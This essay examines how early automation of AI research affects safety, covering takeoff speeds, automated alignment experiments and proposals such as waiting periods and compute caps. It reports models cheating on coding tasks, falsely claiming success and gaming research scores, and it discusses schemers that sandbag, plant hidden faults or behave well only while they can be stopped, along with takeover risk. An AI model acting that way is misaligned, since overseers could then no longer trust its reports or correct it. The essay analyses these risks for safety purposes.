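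As of January 2026, the law only partly addressed companies' internal use of AI. Kwon and Casper found that California and New York require companies to summarize this use every quarter, but don't say which changes call for an earlier update. If research ran at ten times the human pace, companies would make two and a half years of progress between summaries. Regulators also have no independent way to verify the summaries. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but the developer decides which changes are important enough to require a new assessment.

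Secrecy is already a problem before full automation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who believe that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Holding back a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but if the company keeps using it for research, outsiders know even less about what is driving progress.

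### Wider leads and fewer checks on power

The same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader in the four-year example and follows the same path. Without early automation, the rival is a quarter of a year of human-pace progress behind when the leader reaches full automation. With early automation, it is a year behind, because the leader made a year's progress in the last three months. Three months later, when the rival reaches full automation, the gap is 2.5 years in both cases. Early automation therefore widens the lead sooner, but most of the widening comes after full automation.

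The prospect of such a lead could make everyone race harder. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A country might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten or attack it to prevent that. Inside a country, people with secret access to the best models could use them to manipulate important officials. Officials and soldiers can now refuse to take part in a seizure of power, but a government that had automated much of its work would need fewer people to cooperate. Similarly, an AI company with very few human researchers would have fewer people who might object to a dangerous decision.

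Greenblatt points out that keeping a lead still requires compute. After full automation, AI does the research at every leading company, so their research labor is similar and differences in chip supply matter more. A rival with more chips should eventually catch up if it can keep them. For example, if the leader is ahead by 2.5 years of progress at the human pace and moves at ten times that pace, a rival whose extra chips let it move at 15 times the human pace would catch up in six months.

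But Greenblatt suspects that a rival far behind would struggle to keep its chips. The leader could make better use of them and so could pay more, and the rival's investors might press it to sell. A six-month lead would also be a long one at that pace. In the most extreme case, the leader or its AI systems could become powerful enough to take over entirely.

Another possible check is that other people soon get access to similar abilities. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the delay stayed at four months while progress ran at ten times the human pace, the gap would grow to more than three years of progress at the human pace, and unreleased models would be even further ahead.

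Diffusion preserves checks on power, but it also gives more people dangerous abilities that they could misuse. It is safest for abilities that help defenders more than attackers, and Chan and colleagues note that gains in these abilities could make relations between rivals more stable.

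## Can AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities research?

Early automation leaves safety researchers less time before full automation, but they can use AI models too. Suppose full automation is *D* human-pace years away. If AI makes overall progress *c* times as fast, full automation arrives in *D*/*c* calendar years. If AI also makes safety research *s* times as fast, then by that date researchers will have done

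safety work = *D* × *s* / *c*

counted in years of work without AI.

If *D* = 4 and *c* = 2, two years remain. In that time, safety researchers do two years' worth of work without help from AI, three years' worth if *s* is 1.5, and six if *s* is 3. Without early automation, they would have done four years' worth, so early automation results in more safety work only if *s* is greater than *c*.

The formula treats all safety work as equally useful, although work on later models may be worth more. That alone doesn't favor early automation, because if *s* stays below *c* throughout, safety researchers get less done at every level of capability.

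Both multipliers also change over time. In the four-year example, *c* is 1 for the first human-pace year, 2 for the next two and 4 for the last. If *s* is 1, 1.5 and 2 over the same periods, researchers do 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3 years' worth of safety work, and they do the least on the most advanced models. If *s* instead reaches 6 in the last human-pace year, the total is 4, the same as without early automation, and more of the work is on the most advanced models.

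Finally, the formula counts a wrong result as work done, but a convincing, false finding that a model is safe could be worse than no finding.

### Why safety research might fall behind

Capabilities researchers can usually tell from a score whether a change to a training method improved the model, but safety researchers often have no score they can trust. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues suggest that this could make safety research harder to speed up, particularly if models hide their misbehavior. They add that it is unclear whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'.

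In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. For some research, they check whether a number has gone up. In ordinary science, they judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits other data, and later experiments tend to expose mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

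Capabilities research has many metrics to improve. Alignment research has some, such as how often a model cheats, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science. But some alignment work is largely conceptual, such as anticipating dangers that no current model poses and judging whether a whole body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Mistakes also do more harm in alignment. If a flawed idea ruins a training run, the company can try again, but it may not get another chance after releasing a dangerous model.

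*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce badly misleading results even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Nobody can safely give a very capable model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers have to use indirect tests, such as whether a model tells the truth in a staged situation, and then judge what the results imply about its behavior elsewhere. People often get these judgments wrong. An AI trained to win their approval learns to produce work that looks right to them, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

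Models already misreport their work, though often in ways that are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Other mistakes may be harder to see because no person would make them. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming test" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

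Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are no evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model probably share more.

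### Why it might keep up

Much of the time in safety research goes into ordinary engineering. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts of other models' behavior. He wrote that decisions requiring research taste took up only a very small fraction of the team's time.

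Suppose AI makes engineering ten times as fast but doesn't help with judgment. If judgment takes 20% of researchers' time, *s* is 1/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. If judgment takes half their time, *s* is 1.8, which is still close to recent estimates of how much faster AI progress has become at Anthropic.

The actual gains were probably smaller when Leike wrote. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The remaining staff would need to be about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive to make up for the loss. Models have improved a lot since then, but nobody seems to have published a newer figure for safety teams alone.

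Safety research may also gain more from faster researchers because, as Carlsmith notes, alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. In the earlier arithmetic for Anthropic's surveys, making every researcher four times as productive speeds up overall AI progress only 1.5 times. If labor has a weight of 0.8 in safety research, rather than the 0.5 assumed for software research in general, the same productivity gain would make safety research three times as fast. Safety researchers would need to become only about 1.7 times as productive for *s* to match *c*.

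I think this is the best reason to expect *s* to keep up, but the advantage could disappear. If the ordinary first stage of training produced scheming models, researchers might have to train many large models in different ways to learn how to prevent scheming.

Companies could also assign more AI labor to safety. Suppose a company has 5% of its AI agents working on safety and the rest on capabilities. Moving another 5% of its agents to safety would double the AI labor there and cut capabilities labor by about a twentieth. With equal weights for labor and compute, software progress would slow by less than 3%. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues more generally that as AI makes everything easier to build, what people choose to build first matters more. A company in a close race may still not accept even this small slowdown.

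Carlsmith adds that some of the problems with checking AI's work will slow capabilities research too. Models that cheat on coding tasks or flatter users are bad research assistants in any field, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these problems. But companies may fix them first for work that is easy to score, and only late in the takeoff for other work.

### Using each generation to align the next

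In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike, then at the company, and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team had until mid-2027, four years, to align superintelligence. The AI Futures Project now expects full automation in 2027 too.

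Leike argues that people themselves only need to align a model about as good as they are at alignment research, not a superintelligence, and to do it while they can still understand the model's work. That model then helps align a somewhat stronger one, and so on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that an older model always does the aligning, so building these assistants need not advance the most capable models much.

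By January 2026, Leike thought the automated researcher was close and would come from many small improvements to existing models. But Anthropic had made little progress in getting models to do hard tasks without clear criteria for success, despite working on this for much of 2025. Leike proposed making more of the work measurable. In automated auditing, for instance, one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another grades the result. AI could also make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

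A commenter on Leike's post objected that judgment can't easily be separated from the rest of the work, because a model writing code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, and nobody can check every such decision. Leike replied that most of these decisions matter little and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the bolder claim that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the research. It says that dishonesty and cheating remain unsolved and that developers also need ways to monitor very large numbers of agents.

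Carlsmith defends the general strategy of using AI for safety research by arguing that building an aligned human-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the aligned researcher first, and then have much faster help with the remaining work. The strategy might also work where people alone would fail.

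Carlsmith thinks a good deal depends on whether people can evaluate the research. They can examine the output, perhaps with AI's help, or the process that produced it, as a reader might trust a textbook because of its authors' reputation. To learn whether an AI's skill carries over to problems too hard to check, researchers could train it on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones they can still grade. They could also withhold recent string theory results from a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce those results.

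AI could run a great many of these experiments. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. This seems right, but it leaves the hardest work until last, when *c* is likely to be highest.

A scheming AI could defeat the plan even where evaluation is otherwise good, by inserting faults that reviewers wouldn't find or deliberately doing worse research than it could. A company with a capable, honest AI researcher might still fail if it gave safety research too little time or computing power. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working, but says it would be a recipe for disaster if AI greatly sped up capabilities research while safety research still had to wait for people.

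### What automated safety researchers have done

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues cite one case in which AI found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts did. It comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training closes. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct answers, a score of 0.5 means the strong model reached 70% after training on the weak model's answers.

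Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage because they worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week, and they could also invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts.

The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

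Clark (2026) observed in *Import AI 454* that people's only meaningful role in this work had been to propose research directions. The agents had done much better when each received a different direction to explore. A larger experiment that August suggested that agents may not always need even this help.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For seven of these, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

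The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Along with the improvements, the ten chosen methods may have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten lowered the models' scores on a test of this skill, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of the cases. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

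Chen and colleagues also tried something close to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is good evidence that a model can help fix known alignment problems in its successor, but an audit can't measure problems that nobody has thought to look for.

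Neither experiment gives a value for *s*. They show that once somebody has built a good test, AI can be very fast and cheap (about $4 an hour in the August experiment, compared with $150 for each human researcher). Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck to move from having and trying ideas to designing the tests.

The tests may also take longer. In the August experiment, each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to detect them reliably. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. That would lower *s* just as models became more dangerous.

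### Teams that check less

Companies will probably use large teams of agents for safety research, and a team can be less careful than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

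With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, it was about one point lower. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, but much less in the news task. Agents tended to keep to their own part of the job, and reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues found was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent allowed to change any part of the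 program.

A large safety assessment could fail in the same way if each agent ran its own experiment well but none checked whether the combined results showed that the model was safe. A company could easily appoint a lead, but it might not know that it needed one if it had only tested its agents one at a time.

### Does full automation require trust?

One argument implies that safety research can't fall far behind capabilities research. For AI to do all AI research, people have to stop reviewing its work. As models improve, the remaining obstacle is increasingly that people won't accept their work unchecked. A company that hands over all its research must therefore already trust its models, and earning that trust would require solving much of the alignment problem. Companies would also have a commercial reason to solve it, since checking AI's work limits the speed of research.

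But a company can trust an AI's work without trusting the AI. It can test a faster training algorithm by running it, without knowing how the AI that wrote it would behave with more power. It could also split the research into narrow tasks and have different models check one another. A company with a rival close behind might hand the research to AI even if it didn't much trust the models. A company that does trust its model could be wrong to, because a model that behaved well only while people could stop it would look just like an aligned one.

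Companies already delegate a good deal of research to AI without settling these questions. Chan and colleagues write that using AI reliably to oversee other AI is unsolved, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. The argument from trust is most convincing for faults that disrupt everyday research, such as ignoring instructions or inventing results. It is much less reassuring about what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power, because ordinary research may never test that.

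## Is the net effect on safety large or small?

The size of early automation's effect on safety depends on what AI companies would do instead. All of them might stop using models for AI research, or only one might. They might also all keep using models, but for safety research rather than capabilities research.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose full automation would take two more years at the human pace, and AI makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast and safety research 1.2 times as fast. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to need any amount of further safety research up to ten years' worth. The leading company is two months ahead of its closest rival, so if it alone stops using AI for capabilities research, full automation comes two months later. If every company moves its AI agents to safety, capabilities research returns to the human pace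 and safety research runs at twice the human pace.

| What companies do | Months until full automation | Safety research done by then | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early automation continues | 15 | 18 months' worth | 15% |
| One company holds back | 17 | 20 months' worth | 17% |
| Nobody uses AI for AI research | 24 | 24 months' worth | 20% |
| AI agents move to safety research | 24 | 48 months' worth | 40% |

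Early automation lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points compared with restraint by one company, by 5 points compared with a worldwide halt, and by 25 points compared with moving the agents to safety research. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, early automation would match a worldwide halt but still be 20 points worse than moving the agents.

Moving resources to safety could also matter a great deal in a more detailed model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. When the company takes extra compute for safety from its customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting guess. Cutting capabilities research as well improves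 the result by less than one percentage point, at least with the model's standard limit on how much service customers can lose.

Those results depend on how much safety knowledge a given amount of compute produces, which is hard to measure. Safety work can also produce better research assistants, so moving agents to safety work may slow capabilities progress less than expected.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

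A modest speed-up doesn't change the date of full automation much. If full automation is two years away at the human pace, and AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast, it arrives in about 18.5 months, or about five and a half months early. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates by more than that during 2026.

AI may also have contributed less to recent progress than it seems. METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the figure below 50%, because a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute. For example, suppose AI doubles a company's research labor and the company doubles its research compute to match. With the weights Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt (0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute), progress becomes twice as fast,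 but the extra labor alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast.

Whether to count the extra compute again depends on what the company would have done without early automation. If it would have bought the chips anyway, automation accounts only for the 1.46-fold speedup, and two years of progress at the human pace arrive seven or eight months early. If it bought them only because AI could use them, automation accounts for the whole doubling in pace, and the same progress arrives a year early.

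The benefits of early automation may also cancel much of the harm. Safety researchers lose time, but they get better assistants and more realistic models to study, and the pace of research jumps less when full automation arrives. However, two effects of unknown size would cancel only by luck, so being unsure whether early automation is good or bad is no reason to think it hardly matters. Suppose the lost time raises the risk of disaster by 0 to 10 percentage points, the better tools lower it by 0 to 10, and all combinations are equally likely. The net effect is zero on average, but there is a one-in-four chance that it is more than 5 points in one direction or the other.

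Competition reduces the effect of restraint. If one company stops, it delays the most advanced AI by no more than its lead over the next company, unless its example persuades others to slow down too. A whole country has more room to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could do so without losing much, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used only 15% of their compute for capabilities research, they would still be using 1.35 times as much as China could by devoting all of its own. But China might pool its chips while American companies compete with one another. On the other hand, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models by copying their outputs or stealing their algorithms, according to *How to pace the US frontier*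 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

Most of the danger may come after full automation. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects four or five years' worth of progress in the year after it. Suppose the total risk is 20 percentage points, with 2 from AI systems before full automation and 18 from systems after it. If early automation doubled the earlier risk, the total would rise by 2 points. If it changed the later risk by a quarter, the total would rise or fall by 4.5 points. So even if most of the danger comes later, early automation matters unless what companies do before full automation has little influence on what happens afterwards.

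### Reasons to expect a large effect

The speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, AI's help with research made the move from 20% to 100% automation about 2.5 times faster. At that average speed, work that would take two years at human pace takes less than ten months, so full automation arrives about 14 months early. The AI Futures Project's recent estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up implies that full automation arrives ten months early, even if AI's help stops growing.

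Fourteen months could be enough time to pass a law or to build and test a new monitoring system. Even a short delay can be useful. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). That number doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

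An extra year would be decisive if researchers were a year away from reliable safety methods, but not nearly enough if they were ten years away. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. On this view, a year would still be useful, mainly because governments could use it to negotiate a longer slowdown.

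The other reason to expect a large effect is that this may be the last period in which people can check the research themselves. Davidson warned Anthropic's staff in 2023 that dangerous abilities could emerge, and alignment methods could stop working, just when progress sped up most. Suppose people now catch 80% of the serious faults that a model might pass on to its successors. If hurried reviews lower that to 60%, twice as many faults get through. The harm might not appear until well after full automation, when AI does both the research and most of the checking.

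### In a slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, earlier models do a large share of the research that leads to superhuman AI, so how companies use them matters a great deal. The 14-month figure fits this kind of takeoff best, because it is based on the assumption that AI takes over more and more research over a long period.

Companies also get many chances to change how much AI labor they give to safety, and the later chances matter more. Suppose a company develops six generations of models before full automation, each supplying three times as much AI labor as the one before. The sixth generation then supplies two-thirds of all the labor. If the company gives safety 5% of its AI labor in the first five generations and 30% in the sixth, safety gets about 22% of the total.

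That doesn't make it wise to wait. AI labor is most plentiful when research is moving fastest and people have the least time to examine the results. A company that hasn't built good safety tests by then may be unable to use the extra labor well. People may also become less careful after a long series of small steps has gone smoothly.

In a slow takeoff, early automation could make AI development much safer or much more dangerous. A company that uses it mostly for capabilities reaches full automation sooner, with little extra safety research done. If the company instead uses much of it for safety, it could have far more safety research by that point than people could do alone.

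### In a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, earlier models may do little to speed up research before the jump. If they speed it up only 1.3 times, and developers stop using them when the remaining research would take humans two years, the jump would come about five and a half months later. That delay could still matter, because nearly all the preparation has to happen before the jump, but the jump would be about as steep.

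A new kind of AI could cause a jump like this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI design, doesn't expect large language models to lead to superintelligence. In 2025, he argued that far too many of his colleagues dismiss the possibility of a very fast takeoff. He estimated that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. In his view, many of them admit that AI methods could change in important ways, but then answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

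If Byrnes is right, early automation might have little effect on safety. Faster research on language models wouldn't bring the dangerous kind of AI much closer, and safety methods for language models might not work on it. The main exception would be if language models helped people discover that dangerous kind.

Greenblatt replied that Byrnes's scenario is possible but unlikely. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group had built powerful AI. He said he might raise this a little to defer to people who think it more likely. He also thought the huge investment in AI was evidence for a slower takeoff, but only enough to move even odds to two to one.

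Greenblatt considered a less extreme jump more likely. He gave about a 10% chance that a new method or a sudden burst of better algorithms would bring at least two years of progress at once before full automation, and about a 20% chance of such a jump at any time before AI became vastly superhuman. He gave about a 65% chance that language models would lead to full automation, assuming AGI arrives before 2035, but said he hadn't thought this through and could imagine changing it to anything from 30% to 90%.

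Greenblatt estimates a 10% chance of a jump before full automation. If early automation made no difference to safety in those cases, its average effect would shrink by only a tenth, so on this estimate the possibility of abrupt change doesn't make the overall effect small. Someone who shares Byrnes's view would expect the effect to shrink much more.

Early automation may also make a jump more likely. Greenblatt listed the automation of AI research, along with more compute and more research in general, among the things that make sudden breakthroughs more plausible. Suppose early automation raises the chance of a jump from 8% to 10%, and disaster is 30 percentage points more likely with a jump than without one. This effect would then add 0.6 percentage points to the total risk.

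A fast takeoff could also follow a period in which AI companies had automated much of their research, with little visible effect outside. Greenblatt estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance, roughly the difference between a median professional and one in the top sixth. He could easily imagine this rising to between four and six standard deviations, and AI would then pass through the whole human range in months or perhaps weeks. Earlier models would have shaped that AI, and people would have little time afterwards to correct any mistakes, so early automation could affect safety as much as in a slow takeoff.

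### How far companies should hold back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. But he wants companies to slow down because he thinks the world is now at the "most treacherous stretch of the journey." Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could catch up with capabilities.

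Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume, but go as slowly as they can without falling behind. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do.

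In 2023, Davidson advised going very cautiously, and plausibly very slowly, around full automation. That is compatible with moving faster beforehand, though he didn't say companies should. Ord thinks the dangers could be strong reasons against recursive self-improvement and might justify monthly limits on capability growth or compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. Chan and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consider limiting capability growth over a given period. They warn that delay has downsides, such as later medical cures, and that a government could abuse the power to slow research by exempting a favored company.

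None of these positions is an estimate of early automation's net effect on safety. Someone could think the effect is small and still favor a pause because they believe AI is too dangerous at any speed.

### Reporting rules

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for capabilities research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Governments and auditors would then know more about how companies use their models for research, but the reporting rule would not by itself slow early automation.

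Almost any stronger rule would need such checks. A company barred by law from using its newest model for research could secretly run it on unmonitored chips. Audited reports could therefore have a large effect if they made a broader slowdown enforceable, but otherwise their effect would probably be small. Current reporting laws don't require this kind of detail about AI companies' internal research.

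### Company thresholds and waiting periods

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for dramatic acceleration driven by automation. A threshold like this doesn't restrict early automation until the company judges that it has crossed the line, and even then it restrains at most that one company. It also depends on measurements that can arrive late. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out in November.

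On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a stricter experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The delays are short because companies could keep using their slightly older models. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

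A waiting period has more effect as progress speeds up. When AI improves at 1.7 times the human pace, a three-month-old model is behind the newest one by about five months of progress at the human pace. At ten times the human pace, it is 30 months behind. This makes waiting periods better suited to slowing a takeoff than to delaying its start.

Häggström calculates that even if Anthropic made no progress during each 14-day wait, the delay would total only 84 days over six generations of models. Because the commitment covers one company, its rivals could use those days to catch up. Amodei hopes competitors will copy good safety practices, as he says they have before when Anthropic's practices attracted job candidates. If they do, a small delay at one company could become a delay across the industry.

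### Limits on research compute

A limit on compute could have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

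Their proposal combines a slowdown with a shift toward safety. In an example with a slightly looser cap, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Most of the compute then goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%, while research on other subjects, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would apply both limits to the largest AI developers from April 1, 2027. From July, it would also let a state agency restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety.

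The bill would thus slow down several companies, but it wouldn't bring about a worldwide halt. It is not yet law, and it doesn't say how strict the cap should be or how long companies would have to wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support it and think it could, quite optimistically, gain about a year. But they worry it may come too late, since Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches the best human AI researchers is May 2027. They also note that the limits don't cover models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model below this size can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could use if they had to wait several months.

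Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill. He says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could begin to improve itself with little human help in less than a year.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason reported that Casar had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational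 extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill in September that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. Ord's definition covers any use of AI to build better AI, so a ban that used it would end early automation in the United States. Amodei wants to prohibit only "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. That ban would barely affect early automation, since it would take effect only when AI could do all the research.

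A narrow ban could still affect safety a great deal if most of the danger comes after full automation. But companies would reach the limit as quickly as they would without a ban. They would then have models that could do nearly all the work and a strong incentive to keep people involved in name only. Legislators would have to say how much human understanding is enough, and inspectors would need a way to check it.

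Even the broadest American ban would not cause a worldwide halt, because foreign companies could continue. In an open letter in summer 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would not restrict what either country does with its models.
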